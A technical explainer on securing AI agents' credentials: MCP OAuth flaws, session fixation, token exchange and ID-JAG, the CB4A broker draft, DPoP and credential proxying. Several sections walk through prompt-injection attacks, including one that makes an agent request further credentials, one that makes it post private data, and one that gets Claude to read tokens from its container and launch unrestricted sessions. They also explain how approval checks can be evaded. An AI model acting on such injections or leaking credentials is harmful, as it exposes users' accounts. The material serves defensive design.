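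The near-universal rate of registration flaws needs careful interpretation because the study tested only servers that offered automatic registration, which is meant to accept unknown clients. The danger comes from also accepting any return address. Even without counting registration flaws, 102 of the 119 servers had a PKCE or consent-page flaw, so the finding of widespread weakness doesn't depend on how one judges open registration.

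Attackers can also combine some flaws. One document-management server accepted a substituted return address and did not require PKCE. An attacker could redirect the authorization code to their own site and exchange it for an access token without the secret that PKCE would have required. The researchers did not use such attacks to access real users' data.

Of the 119 servers, 81 also logged in to an outside service for their users, the arrangement Alice exploits. None of the nine tests checked whether the person who opened such a login link was the person who had requested it, so the results do not show how many of the 81 servers are vulnerable to Alice's attack.

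### Checking the user at both ends

A server can stop Alice by sending the browser to a page on its own site before GitHub. The Model Context Protocol specification gives this "connect page" as an example, though it lets servers use other methods as long as they verify the user. In the crash-reporting case, a complete check would work as follows:

1. Alice's agent calls the tool. The server identifies Alice from the access token her client sent, records that she wants to connect GitHub, and returns the address of its connect page.
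2. When someone opens the page, the server reads the browser's session cookie, or asks the person to log in. It compares that user's permanent identifier with the one it recorded for the request. If Bob has opened Alice's link, the identifiers differ and the server stops.
3. If they match, the server creates a state value tied to Alice, her browser session and the GitHub connector. It then redirects the browser to GitHub.
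4. When the browser returns with a code, the server checks the state and the browser session again. It also checks that the code has arrived at the return address reserved for GitHub. Only then does it exchange the code and store the tokens.

The last step is easy to neglect, but a server that checks only the connect page is open to attack. Alice could open that page herself, pass the check, copy the GitHub address from her browser and send it to Bob. The specification describes what follows the connect page as a normal OAuth flow. That flow is safe only if it ties the state to Alice's browser.

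The separate return address is meant to prevent COAT. Würtele and colleagues stress that giving each connector its own address doesn't help unless the client also compares the address with the connector recorded at the start. If several tenants share a broker, the record must also identify the tenant, unless every connector already has a globally unique identifier.

A browser won't send the application's session cookie to a broker run by another company. Luo and colleagues recommend a "post-redirect" design for this case. After GitHub returns the browser to the broker, the broker redirects it to the application. The application identifies the user from its cookie and sends the user's identifier to the broker, along with the application's API key. The broker completes the login only if it created the connection for that user.

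If an attacker can choose where this extra redirect leads, the victim's code may go to the attacker instead of the application. The researchers found two such flaws in Microsoft's services, one of which Microsoft rated critical, and both are now fixed. The broker should accept only an exact address that the developer has registered, without wildcards.

### Who has adopted the check

Luo and colleagues name Amazon, Microsoft and Arcade.dev among the vendors that have adopted their countermeasures. Amazon added the post-redirect check and unique return addresses for connectors to AgentCore. Microsoft's two brokers already resisted session fixation when the researchers examined them, and Microsoft's fixes dealt with COAT and open redirects.

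Arcade.dev made user verification mandatory. Developers can have users sign in to Arcade.dev, which suits prototypes and internal projects, or have their own application confirm who is logged in. The company had also proposed the URL login procedure for MCP and changed the proposal after the researchers reported the problem. Alibaba Cloud's *Obtain an OAuth Access Token* describes a similar check, in which the application verifies the logged-in user before the broker obtains the token.

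When the researchers spoke in August 2025, two of the five services they had found open to session fixation had fixed it, one was working on a fix and two were still vulnerable.

Even where a broker offers the check, developers may have to build part of it. AWS's *OAuth 2.0 authorization URL session binding* explains that a starter toolkit handles the final confirmation during local development. Once the agent runs on Amazon's service, the developer's web application must host the return page, verify the browser session and call AgentCore to complete the login. A developer who copies a working local example without reading further could easily miss these steps.

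### What the check leaves open

The post-redirect check relies on the application to report the user's identity honestly. That is reasonable when Alice is just a user of an honest application, but a malicious tenant can report any identity, so Client ID Confusion needs a separate defence. Würtele and colleagues would require a broker either to register each tenant separately with GitHub or to show its own consent page naming the tenant. Separate registration is a lot of work for a broker with many tenants and connectors, and adding the broker's own page can leave users with two consent screens for one login.

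A legitimate application can also supply the wrong identity. AgentCore accepts a plain user identifier that the application sends in a header. If an attacker can alter that identifier before it reaches the broker, the broker may compare the browser's user with the wrong person. AWS intends this option for development and for companies with their own user identifiers. For production systems with a login provider, AWS recommends a signed token, whose issuer, signature and expiry AgentCore can check.

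Agents inside chat apps such as Slack and Telegram are harder to protect because a browser can reopen the app after a login but usually can't return the user to the agent's conversation in a way that proves who they are. Microsoft's Copilot Studio displays a PIN in the browser, which the user copies into the chat. If Alice sends Bob her link, the PIN appears on Bob's screen, and she can't complete the connection without it. She could still persuade Bob to read it to her. Luo and colleagues regard a direct, automatic return to the chat as the long-term solution.

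## Enterprise-managed authorization: exchanging one token for a narrower one

Alice's attack works because the server sends out a login link that someone else can open. A company can avoid many of these links by using its identity provider, the service (such as Okta) where employees sign in once to reach all their work applications. The identity provider gives the AI application a signed statement about the employee, and the application trades that statement for an access token at an outside service. Nobody has to approve the connection in a browser. This is safe only if each token in the chain works in just one place.

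### Why a server must not forward the client's token

In the crash-report example, the MCP server needs one token from the AI application and another for GitHub. Its developer could save work by having the application send a single token that GitHub accepts, which the server would forward unchecked. The Model Context Protocol specification forbids this shortcut, called token passthrough. A server may accept only tokens issued for its own use and must not pass on any others.

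If the developer also connects a badly run calendar server that receives the same token, a thief could steal it there. The thief could then impersonate the developer to GitHub, the crash-reporting server, and every other server that accepts the token. GitHub also can't tell from the token which server sent a request, so it can't block one server without blocking the rest. With the two logins described earlier, the crash-reporting server has its own GitHub token, which the developer can revoke separately.

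To get a token that works at only one server, the client names that server in the "resource" parameter, which the OAuth standard RFC 8707 defines. An MCP client must include the parameter both when it sends the user to log in and when it collects the token. The value is the server's web address, including the path if several MCP servers share a host. The authorization server records that address in the token, usually in a claim called "aud", for audience. On each request, the MCP server checks that the token was issued for it and returns a 401 error if it wasn't.

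The client must send the parameter even to an authorization server that doesn't support it. A server that ignores it may issue a token with no stated audience, which the MCP server should reject. A developer who wants the connection to work will be tempted to remove the audience check instead.

The July 2026 version of MCP applies the same principle to the client's own credentials. A client must not reuse credentials from one authorization server at another (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

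### Token exchange, and who is acting

A client that can't forward a token can ask an authorization server to exchange it for one meant for a different target. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) standardizes this process. The client sends a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for, and can specify the new token's type, audience and scope. It can also send an actor token, which identifies whoever will do the work. Whether the new token is narrower depends on the authorization server's policy.

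RFC 8693 distinguishes two results. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell an agent from the employee. With delegation, the token identifies both. The user stays in the "sub" (subject) claim, and the agent goes in a separate "act" (actor) claim:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "release-notes-agent" }
}
```

Here the release-notes agent is acting for Maria. If it hands the job to another agent, the new agent's claim goes on the outside, and the earlier claim is nested inside it as a record. Of these actors, a service considers only the outermost when deciding whether to allow a request.

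The "act" claim lets a service apply stricter rules to agents than to people, though it doesn't restrict the agent by itself. It also improves the audit log. If a page is deleted in Maria's name, a log of impersonated requests can't show whether Maria deleted it or an agent did after reading a malicious comment.

### John Connor's agent gets a token

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) applies token exchange to services run by different companies. The signed statement in this design, called an ID-JAG after the title, is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a set of claims with a signature that the recipient can check using the issuer's public key. The overall pattern is known as Cross App Access, and MCP's version is Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

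In the worked example, an employee named John Connor at a company called Cyberdyne uses an AI application with another company's tool. The application is labeled an "AI agent" but is an ordinary OAuth client.

| Step | The client sends | The client receives | In the model's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Connor's browser to Cyberdyne's identity provider | ID token | Nothing |
| Token exchange | ID token to the identity provider | ID-JAG | Nothing |
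| Access token request | ID-JAG to the tool vendor's authorization server | Access token | Nothing |
| Tool call | Access token to the vendor's programming interface | The tool's reply | Tool name, arguments and result, but no token |

The last column assumes that the client's code writes these requests. If a developer let the model write them, all three tokens would enter its context.

Connor signs in as he would to any work application, and the client receives an ID token, which is a signed record of the login. After the client finds out which authorization server protects the tool, it sends the identity provider an exchange request. The table shortens web addresses to host names and omits the standard prefixes.

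| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| grant_type | token-exchange | Asks to trade one token for another |
| requested_token_type | id-jag | The kind of token wanted |
| audience | authorization-server.saas-tool.example | The server that will accept the ID-JAG |
| resource | api.saas-tool.example | The interface the client wants to use |
| scope | agent.read agent.write | The permissions requested |
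| subject_token | Connor's ID token | Identifies the employee |
| subject_token_type | id_token | The kind of token supplied |
| client_assertion | A statement signed with the client's key | Proves which application is asking |

The identity provider checks that the ID token was issued to the application presenting it, so another application can't use a stolen token. It then applies the administrator's policy on whether this application may act for Connor at this vendor, and with which scopes. It can grant fewer scopes than the application requested, refuse the request, or require Connor to log in again with a stronger method. In this example, it grants all the requested scopes.

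| Claim | ID token from the login | ID-JAG |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | idp.cyberdyne-corp.example | idp.cyberdyne-corp.example |
| sub (user) | Connor's identifier | The same identifier |
| aud (audience) | ai-agent-app.example | authorization-server.saas-tool.example |
| client_id | Absent | ai-agent-app.example |
| resource | Absent | api.saas-tool.example |
| scope | Absent | agent.read agent.write |
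| jti (unique number) | Absent | Present |
| Lifetime, from iat to exp | 3,600 seconds | 60 seconds |

The exchange is necessary because the two tokens have different audiences. The ID token is meant only for the AI application, so sending it to the vendor would be another form of passthrough. The ID-JAG is meant only for the vendor's authorization server, so it doesn't work at the tool, and the client must not reuse it at any other authorization server.

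The vendor's authorization server verifies the ID-JAG's signature and checks that the ID-JAG names the server as its audience and that the client_id matches the application making the request. It then finds Connor's account, applies its own rules and issues its own access token, possibly with fewer scopes. In the example, this token lasts a day, although the ID-JAG lasted only a minute. The client attaches the access token to the tool call, and the model receives the result.

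Connor's ID-JAG has no "act" claim, so the vendor can tell that the AI application is acting for Connor, but not which of the application's agents is doing so. The vendor learns more than it would under pure impersonation, but less than under full delegation. The draft allows an "act" claim, and an actor token in the request, but leaves the rules for both to later work. Parecki and colleagues warn that the client's identity can't substitute for the actor's. They also describe a risk that the later rules would need to address, which is that a client could pair a valid user token with an unrelated actor token and obtain an ID-JAG that overstates the actor's authority.

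### What administrators gain and employees lose

Without central management, each employee has to authorize each MCP server separately, and the company has to revoke access service by service when someone leaves. Anthropic's *Authorize MCP connectors for your entire organization* describes central management in Claude, where a "connector" is a link to an MCP server. An administrator chooses which roles receive a connector and which scopes Claude may request for them. Employees then find it already connected when they log in. Slack adds that companies can ensure people connect only with their work accounts.

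When a company removes a user, that user can't get new access tokens, but Anthropic tells server developers that tokens they have already issued stay valid. Central revocation can therefore be slower than Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* page suggests when it describes it as "taking effect immediately" across all clients. If Connor's token lasts a day, a copy of it could work until the next morning unless the vendor cancels it. Anthropic gives one hour as an example of a shorter lifetime, which doesn't inconvenience users because the client renews the token automatically.

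The central list may also be incomplete. Administrators can require a connector to use the identity provider or leave individual sign-in on as a fallback, and employees can still add personal connectors. Rebholz's *Anthropic Enterprise-Managed Auth* recommends that every enterprise turn the feature on, but warns that companies may then think they have solved the whole problem.

Employees no longer see a consent screen for each connection. *Enterprise-managed auth is GA and your MCP server needs a new grant* (2026), by WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that these screens often let people choose an account, a workspace and permissions. The server now has to work these out from the claims in the ID-JAG.

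The consent screen also gave people a chance to stop an unexpected connection. If a prompt injection led the model to call a tool the employee had never used, Claude would normally show a "Connect" card. With managed authorization, Claude gets the token in the background and retries the call. The employee may see nothing unusual unless the client separately asks them to approve tool calls. Losing this check matters, although people who click through dozens of consent screens probably don't read them carefully.

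In return, the company avoids some of the attacks described earlier. Alice has no login link to send as long as the fallback is off. Claude's managed authorization also doesn't support dynamic client registration, the feature behind the most common flaw in the survey by Zhou and colleagues. The identity provider writes a fixed client ID into each ID-JAG, so the vendor must already know the client. If the vendor's ordinary login remains open to unknown clients, that login still has the flaw.

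### Atlassian's rollout

Atlassian, which makes Jira and Confluence, described its implementation while it was in private beta. An employee signs in to Claude through their employer's identity provider, Claude obtains an ID-JAG, and Atlassian's authorization server exchanges it for an ordinary Atlassian token with its own limits. Atlassian checks the ID-JAG once, centrally, because it didn't want each of its products to trust tokens from outside companies. Matching people to accounts was harder, because identity providers may identify the same employee by an internal number, an email address or something else. Atlassian therefore requires a verified identity claim in each ID-JAG.

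Atlassian's *Configure enterprise-managed authentication* now has setup instructions for Okta and for a newer option in which Claude issues the assertion itself. It also warns that, under managed authorization, the identity provider's policies control access instead of Atlassian's existing list of permitted MCP domains. An administrator who had relied on that list would need to recreate its restrictions elsewhere.

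An identity provider can't narrow a token much when the target offers only broad permissions. In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help-desk product, one scope covers the tools that change data, including one for creating customer requests and another for approving or declining pending ones (Atlassian, 2026). An identity provider therefore can't use scopes to let an agent file requests without also letting it decide approvals. In September 2026, Atlassian added a data policy that lets administrators limit how outside AI tools read and write Jira and Confluence data, with different rules for particular spaces and classification levels. Atlassian enforces these finer limits itself because the scopes can't express them.

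Tokens may also grow broader as the agent works. When an MCP server rejects a request for lack of scope, the client should request a new token that adds the missing scopes to those it requested before. The administrator's policy limits which scopes a token can have, but by the end of a long session a token can have nearly all of them.

Anthropic made managed authorization generally available on 24 August 2026, according to WorkOS, with Okta as the only supported identity provider. Ten connectors supported it, including Atlassian's, and VS Code had offered a preview since June. In Anthropic's launch post, *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an engineer at the finance company Ramp, a customer, reports setting up 2,000 employees through Okta. This endorsement is good evidence that the system works at that scale, but it doesn't test the system's security.

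The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have declared their extension stable, but the underlying ID-JAG specification was still a draft in the OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) when version 04 appeared on 21 May 2026. Parecki (2026) told the group that this version included feedback from companies building the system. IETF drafts expire after six months unless a new version replaces them, so version 04 was due to expire on 22 November 2026.

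The draft lets a client submit the same ID-JAG again when its access token expires, while Anthropic tells servers to accept each one only once. Anthropic's rule is safer and adds little inconvenience when the client can get a new ID-JAG without involving the user.

### The identity provider as a single point of trust

Anyone who controls the identity provider, or steals its signing key, can produce an ID-JAG for any employee and use it at every vendor that trusts the provider, subject to the vendor's other checks. This risk is serious, but much of it existed before ID-JAG, because the draft covers only vendors that already rely on the same provider for employee logins. The attacker could already log in to those vendors as any employee. ID-JAG mainly makes the misuse easier to automate, because the attacker doesn't have to go through a login page for each service.

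Claude-issued assertions are useful for companies without a supported identity provider, but Anthropic then runs both the application that requests access and the service that confirms the employee's identity. The vendor must trust Anthropic as an issuer, even though its users don't log in to the vendor through Claude. A break-in at the issuing service could expose accounts that the company's own identity provider would have protected. The assertions were in beta when Anthropic described them, and Atlassian announced support on 3 November 2026.

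The vendor also has to look up the user by email address, because the user identifier in a Claude-issued assertion doesn't match the vendor's records. Anthropic warns that anyone who runs an identity provider can put any address in the email field. An attacker could open a workspace at the vendor, register their own identity provider there, and sign an assertion containing Connor's email address. If the vendor searched all its customers' accounts for that address, it would give the attacker a token for Connor's account.

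To prevent this, the vendor must first match the assertion to one workspace, then look for the user only among that workspace's members. It should trust an email address only if it has verified the address itself or the workspace has proved it owns the address's domain. The vendor must also compare the issuer's full web address, because Claude's issuer addresses for different customers differ only at the end. A vendor that checked only the host name would accept one customer's assertions in another's workspace. Given the flaws Zhou and colleagues found in MCP servers, some vendors will probably get these checks wrong.

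### The tokens the client still holds

Managed authorization removes the need to paste a key into a chat or configuration file, but the client still holds an access token that a thief may be able to copy and use. The client may also hold a refresh token from the identity provider, which is more valuable because it could be used to get access tokens for every service the administrator has approved. During the beta, according to Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors*, Claude obtained a long-lived refresh token of this kind at sign-in and used it to get new assertions without involving the user. The identity provider must check that the refresh token belongs to the client presenting it, so a thief would normally need the client's own credential too.

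Parecki and colleagues recommend ID-JAG only for clients that have such a credential. Anthropic tells vendors to require Claude's secret or key "if that client has" one, which implies that some registrations have neither. In those cases, anyone who supplied Claude's public client ID could use a stolen ID-JAG until it expired or Claude used it. The draft includes key binding as an optional defence.

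The Agentic AI Foundation expects some clients to implement the exchange directly, and names Claude, Cursor and Docker. A gateway could instead obtain the access token and add it to the request after the request leaves the client, which would keep that token out of the program that runs the model as well as the model's context.

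## The Credential Broker for Agents draft: issuing, binding and rotating short-lived credentials

A broker can add a token to each of the agent's requests, or it can give the agent a token that expires before a thief can do much with it. Hartman (2026) describes both methods in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* and prefers the short-lived token.

CB4A is one person's proposal, not a standard. Kenneth Hartman, an instructor at the security training organization SANS Institute, submitted it in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the IETF. He calls it "early-stage" in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*. In late August, the IETF's status page listed only the first version and no working group behind it. That version was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and no revision appears to have followed, so the draft has probably lapsed. Sweeney (2026)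 has since put forward another individual draft on the same problem in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*.

Hartman motivates the draft with the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that held keys for many AI providers. The draft describes a design and reports no tests. Its figure of less than 10 milliseconds for an automatic approval is a target.

### Three ways to use a stored key

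With proxying, the agent sends its request to the broker without the service's credential. The broker adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the reply. It can inspect and filter all of this traffic, but it has to be able to parse each service's format.

With minting, the broker uses the stored credential to obtain a short-lived token with narrower permissions, and the agent uses that token to call the service directly. Large providers already support this. For example, AWS issues temporary keys with a policy attached, and a GitHub App can get a token limited to particular repositories. For other services, Hartman suggests the token exchange protocol described earlier.

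With wrapping, the broker hands over the real long-lived key and schedules its revocation for the end of the task. If the revocation fails, the agent keeps a working key indefinitely.

| | Proxying | Minting | Wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A short-lived token | The real key |
| Added delay | A second network hop on every call | One request to the broker per token | None, by Hartman's account |
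| Compatible services | Any | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Any |
| Exposure if someone robs the agent | Minimal | Until the token expires | Until revocation succeeds |
| Hartman's advice | Fallback | First choice | Old services only |

Like wrapping, proxying works with any service, but it doesn't give away the key. Wrapping is simpler to build, but that seems a poor reason to give a permanent key to a program that strangers can manipulate.

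The advantages of minting also shrink as token lifetimes get shorter. An agent that makes one call per token has to contact the broker before every call, which may take longer than a proxy's extra hop. CB4A does not issue tokens when its decision service, delivery service, vault or log is down, so an agent with 60-second tokens would stop working within about a minute. Hartman nevertheless lists the proxy as a single point of failure and says that minting has none.

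### One message to a Slack channel

Hartman's sample request comes from an agent that wants to post a weekly summary in a Slack channel called #engineering.

The agent must first prove its identity without a stored password. CB4A uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE, the software that implements it. SPIRE checks the machine and the process, then issues a certificate that names the user and the session and lasts an hour by default.

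The agent then signs a "task request envelope" that specifies the service, the action (chat.postMessage), the channel, the scope and a lifetime of 60 seconds. Another field holds the agent's reason, here "Post weekly standup summary".

A service called the policy decision point checks the certificate and compares the request with the company's rules and the agent's past behavior. It may narrow the scope. If it approves the request, it sends a signed decision to a second service, the credential delivery point. That service fetches the stored Slack credential from a vault, uses it to obtain the short-lived token and erases its own copy. It also records a lease, an entry showing which token it issued and when it expires.

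The agent receives the token and posts the message. The token expires after 60 seconds, and the agent must then request another from the broker. The broker logs every step in storage that neither service can alter.

However, Slack can't issue the token in this example. According to Slack's *Using token rotation*, its access tokens last 12 hours if the developer turns rotation on and never expire otherwise. As a fallback for such services, CB4A's delivery point issues its own 60-second token and runs a small proxy that accepts that token and adds the Slack token. The draft's main example of a short-lived credential would therefore use proxying in practice.

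Hartman also treats the agent as a single program, although the token is safer with the harness than with code written by the model.

### Separating the decision from the key

Hartman bars the decision point from handling credentials and the delivery point from making policy decisions. The decision point is more exposed to hostile input because it has to read requests from agents that an attacker may control, but anyone who breaks into it will find no keys to steal.

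The separation protects less than Hartman suggests with the claim that "compromise of one does not yield the other". An attacker who controls the decision point can sign approvals, and the delivery point will issue tokens for those approvals. The long-lived keys stay in the vault, but the attacker still gets short-lived access to whatever those keys can open.

A break-in at the delivery point is worse, and Hartman rates it as critical. The delivery point has permission to fetch keys from the vault, so an attacker who controls it may not have to wait for an approved request. The vault's access rules would then have to stop the attacker. The draft, however, describes the remaining risk as the brief moment when a key is in memory.

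### Why the agent's reason doesn't count

The reason in the envelope goes into the log to help investigators after an incident, but the decision point must not consider it. A model that has followed a prompt injection can write "Post weekly standup summary" as easily as one that hasn't, and an attacker can refine the wording until it works. Hartman concludes that ignoring the field removes this risk entirely.

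That is true only of automatic decisions. CB4A has three approval tiers:

| Tier | Requests | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low-risk, permitted in advance and typical of the agent | The decision point, automatically |
| 2 | Moderate-risk or unusual | A person, through a notification |
| 3 | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person who also passes a login check with a security key or similar device |

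In the second tier, a human approver sees the agent's reason next to the requested action, so a persuasive lie can still affect the decision. It would be safer to hide the reason until the approver has judged the rest of the request.

By default, CB4A denies a second-tier request if nobody answers within five minutes. Hartman worries that people who receive too many requests will approve them without reading them. The draft proposes limits on how many requests an agent can send, pauses after a run of approvals, and occasional test requests to check that approvers are paying attention. Hartman accepts that these measures won't fully solve the problem.

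A more basic limit of the automatic tier is that the envelope names the channel but doesn't contain the message. If a prompt injection makes the agent post a customer's private data in #engineering, the request looks the same as one to post the weekly summary, so the decision point approves it.

### Tying a token to a private key

To stop a thief from using a copied token, Hartman relies on DPoP, an OAuth standard for sender-constrained tokens, also known as RFC 9449.

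Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the procedure. The client creates a private key and a matching public key. When it asks for a token, it signs a short statement with the private key, and the authorization server ties the new token to the public key. The client then signs a fresh statement, called a proof, for each request. A proof contains:

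- the request's method and web address
- the time
- a unique number
- a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the token
- in some cases, an unpredictable value that the server supplied earlier

The resource server checks the signature, compares these details with the request, and confirms that the key is the one tied to the token. A thief who finds only the token in a log can't produce a valid proof.

All of this depends on the resource server's checks. Fett and colleagues expect a server that doesn't support DPoP to accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, so a company could install DPoP on its own side and gain nothing at that service. For services without DPoP, Hartman proposes that the broker's proxy check the proof and then add the real credential.

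DPoP also fails if the attacker steals the private key along with the token, as Lodderstedt and colleagues warn. Keeping the key in a hardware module prevents that theft, but hostile code running inside the client can still get signatures from the module while the client is online. It could also create proofs with future dates and send them elsewhere for later use. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the server supplies. Proofs made in advance hardly matter with a 60-second token, because each proof contains the token's hash and is useless once the token expires.

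A DPoP proof doesn't cover the body of the request either. In the Slack example, it would show that the client meant to call chat.postMessage, but not what text it meant to post. DPoP also can't stop a prompt injection, because the genuine client signs the request with its own key.

Hartman's draft requires DPoP in its security rules but omits it from the feature list for a minimum deployment, adding it only at the next level. A company that built the minimum version, which Hartman calls "a complete system", would issue plain bearer tokens.

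### Rotation, leases and revocation

"Rotation" can mean two things. An operator rotates an API key by creating a new one and cancelling the old one, perhaps every 90 days. The authorization server rotates refresh tokens, and does so much more often.

Each time the client uses a refresh token, the server returns a new one with the access token and cancels the old one. If a thief copies the refresh token and both the thief and the real client try to use it, the second to do so will present a cancelled token. The server can't tell which is the thief, so it revokes the current refresh token and the user has to log in again. Lodderstedt and colleagues require either this method or sender-constrained refresh tokens for clients that have no credential of their own.

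Rotation detects a stolen refresh token only when both the thief and the real client try to use it. If the real client never refreshes again, perhaps because its user has abandoned the agent, the thief can keep renewing access unnoticed. The broker must also save each new refresh token before it loses the old one. Slack allows a short grace period, according to WorkOS.

CB4A doesn't give the agent a refresh token. Its leases are non-renewable by default, so a thief can't extend a stolen token, and the agent has to make a new request that the decision point can refuse. The broker may still hold a refresh token for the service where the agent can't access it.

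The delivery point can also revoke a token early if it detects something suspicious. One way it does this is by planting fake credentials that no honest agent would use. If an agent uses one, Hartman would have the broker revoke all of that agent's credentials and isolate its sessions.

But revocation takes time to spread. A service may run on many servers, some of which have cached an earlier decision that the token was valid or have temporarily lost contact with the system that revoked it. Hartman accepts that revocation will always be delayed at services that cache these decisions. The draft mentions three revocation strategies without defining them, and relies mainly on very short lifetimes. This is sensible, because a server can check an expiry time against its own clock without having to receive a revocation notice.

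### How long a stolen token keeps working

Suppose a token lasts for a time L, and a thief copies it at time t after its creation. The thief then has L − t before it expires. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, t averages L/2, so the thief has L/2 left on average.

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time left after theft |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token in Hartman's Slack example | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
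| GitHub App user token | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Slack access token with rotation | 12 hours | 6 hours |
| API key that an operator replaces every 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |

The figure for the GitHub lifetime comes from WorkOS. On average, the 90-day key is exposed for almost 130,000 times as long as the 60-second token. Short lifetimes help most when a thief is slow to get the credential, for example by reading the previous day's log.

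The short lifetime hinders a fast thief much less. Malicious code in the agent can copy a token as soon as it arrives and use it for the full 60 seconds, long enough for a script to send many requests. The calculation also covers only a single theft, but an attacker who remains in the agent can take each new token as the broker issues it.

Hartman's second example has the same weakness. An agent needs to read monitoring data from AWS, query a database, create a ticket in Jira and notify a team in Slack. It requests a separate credential for each step, so an attacker who takes over during the first step finds only a token for reading that data. Hartman says the attacker can't move on to the other three services because their credentials "do not exist yet".

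This is correct for a thief who has only the token. But a prompt injection controls the agent, and can make it request the other credentials from the broker. The decision point would probably approve at least some of these requests automatically, because those credentials are part of the agent's normal work. When the one-hour certificate expires, SPIRE checks the program again, but the program is still genuine, and SPIRE cannot detect what text the model has read. The approval rules therefore matter more than the token's lifetime against this attacker.

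### The case for giving the agent nothing

In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, a July 2026 post on the website of the open-source agent gateway Agentgateway, Posta calls Hartman's preference for minting "backward" and argues that most companies should use proxying first. Posta works on a commercial version of the gateway that does this proxying, so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the arguments don't depend on the product.

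Posta would accept minting if every service checked sender-constrained tokens. Services don't make this check for GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys or the great majority of OAuth tokens for business software, so a minted token is usually a short-lived bearer token. It is also a reusable secret held by a program that might give it away without any attack, simply because another party asked for help and the model was trying to finish the task. A shorter lifetime reduces the harm from such a leak, while proxying prevents the leak because the program never holds a reusable secret.

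Hartman's own rules partly support the same conclusion. The draft requires DPoP, and requests to services that don't support it go through the proxy. If Posta is right that few services support DPoP, a company that followed the draft strictly would proxy requests to most services and mint credentials only for the rest.

The draft's network security advice also supports this conclusion. To stop agents from bypassing the broker, Hartman recommends blocking direct traffic between agents and the services the broker covers, but minting depends on that traffic. Hartman also suggests a checkpoint on the route to inspect outgoing tokens. Every call would then go through an intermediary, so minting would lose part of its speed advantage.

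Posta overstates the case in claiming that nothing on the agent's side "is worth stealing". In the agentgateway design, the user logs in through the company's identity provider, and the client sends the resulting token to the gateway with every tool call. The client therefore holds a reusable credential, even if the model never sees it. The gateway uses this identity token to find the user's GitHub token, so a thief who copied the identity token and could reach the gateway might be able to make GitHub requests as that user. This is still better than losing the GitHub token, because the gateway's rules would apply and the company could block the thief in one place.

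### Protecting the store of tokens

A proxy also has to store everyone's tokens. Posta admits that the gateway's database, which holds every user's GitHub and Slack tokens, is a "high-value target". Managed authorization also needs a store, because something has to keep the access token between calls. Minting needs one too, because its broker uses stored credentials to obtain the short-lived ones.

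In a second post, from August 2026, Posta asks how many tokens an attacker could read after taking over the controller, the part of the gateway that stores and decrypts them. The controller uses a separate key to encrypt each token, then encrypts that key with a master key. How many tokens the attacker could read depends on who controls the master key.

| Location of the master key | What an attacker in the controller can read |
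|---|---|
| In the gateway's own cluster | Every token, offline and without leaving a record |
| In AWS's key management service, which the controller can call freely | Every token while the attacker stays connected, with a record of each decryption |
| In the same AWS service, with a separate broker approving each decryption | Only tokens for requests that the broker has approved |

Posta rejects the first arrangement for anything beyond a simple demonstration. The second doesn't prevent the theft, but the company can see it happening and cut off access to the key.

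The third applies Hartman's separation of duties to decryption. The controller has the encrypted tokens but no standing permission to decrypt them, while the broker can grant that permission but has no tokens. Before granting it, the broker checks the user's identity token and a second statement, which the gateway signs for that one request and which expires after about 30 seconds. The permission covers only that user's credential for that service. An attacker who has compromised the controller may have collected many identity tokens but can't forge the gateway's signature.

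This is a much stronger design than a single program that can decrypt everything. But the controller still handles each decrypted token on its way to the gateway, so an attacker who stayed in the controller could copy tokens one at a time as their owners used them. A copied GitHub token might then work for hours or months. An attacker who also took over the broker could decrypt the whole store. Posta acknowledges that the extra check adds delay, code and another component to protect, and that the AWS version has trouble scaling. The post gives no measurements of the delay and no results from an attempted attack.

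For services like Slack and GitHub, Posta's argument is stronger, because a proxy keeps the service's token away from the agent without waiting for those companies to adopt DPoP or offer shorter token lifetimes. Minting makes more sense where the service can issue a narrowly scoped token itself and the agent exchanges so much data with it that a proxy would slow the work. Red Hat's *The last mile* recommends starting with services such as AWS, which can enforce an agent's limits themselves, and adding proxies for those that can't.

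## Anthropic's Managed Agents and Infisical's Agent Vault: adding credentials outside the sandbox

A proxy can add an agent's credential at the tool call or on the network connection. In the first case, the model calls a named tool, such as one that creates a GitHub issue, and the proxy attaches the credential when it carries out the call. This works only if someone has built a tool for the service. In the second case, a program in the sandbox sends an ordinary web request, and the proxy adds the credential before forwarding the request. This works with most programs that send web requests, including ones the model has just written, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic first.

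Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, started with the first method for most services and later added the second for command-line programs. Agent Vault, from the secrets-management company Infisical, mainly uses the second.

### When the code and the keys shared a container

Anthropic first ran each agent in a single container, which held the harness, the sandbox and the session (a log of everything that happened in the task). This made file edits simple, but code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work.

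In the redesign, the harness runs outside the container. It sends the sandbox the name of a tool and some input, and gets text back. The session log is stored separately from both, so a new harness can continue the task if the old one crashes.

Security was only one reason for the change. In the old design, a container failure destroyed the session, and engineers couldn't easily debug a container that held a customer's data. The new design is also faster, because Claude can start work before a sandbox exists. Anthropic measured a drop of roughly 60% in the median wait for the first piece of a response, and of over 90% at the 95th percentile.

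Anthropic decided against keeping one container and relying on narrowly scoped tokens, because that works only if the model can't do much harm with a limited token, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve.

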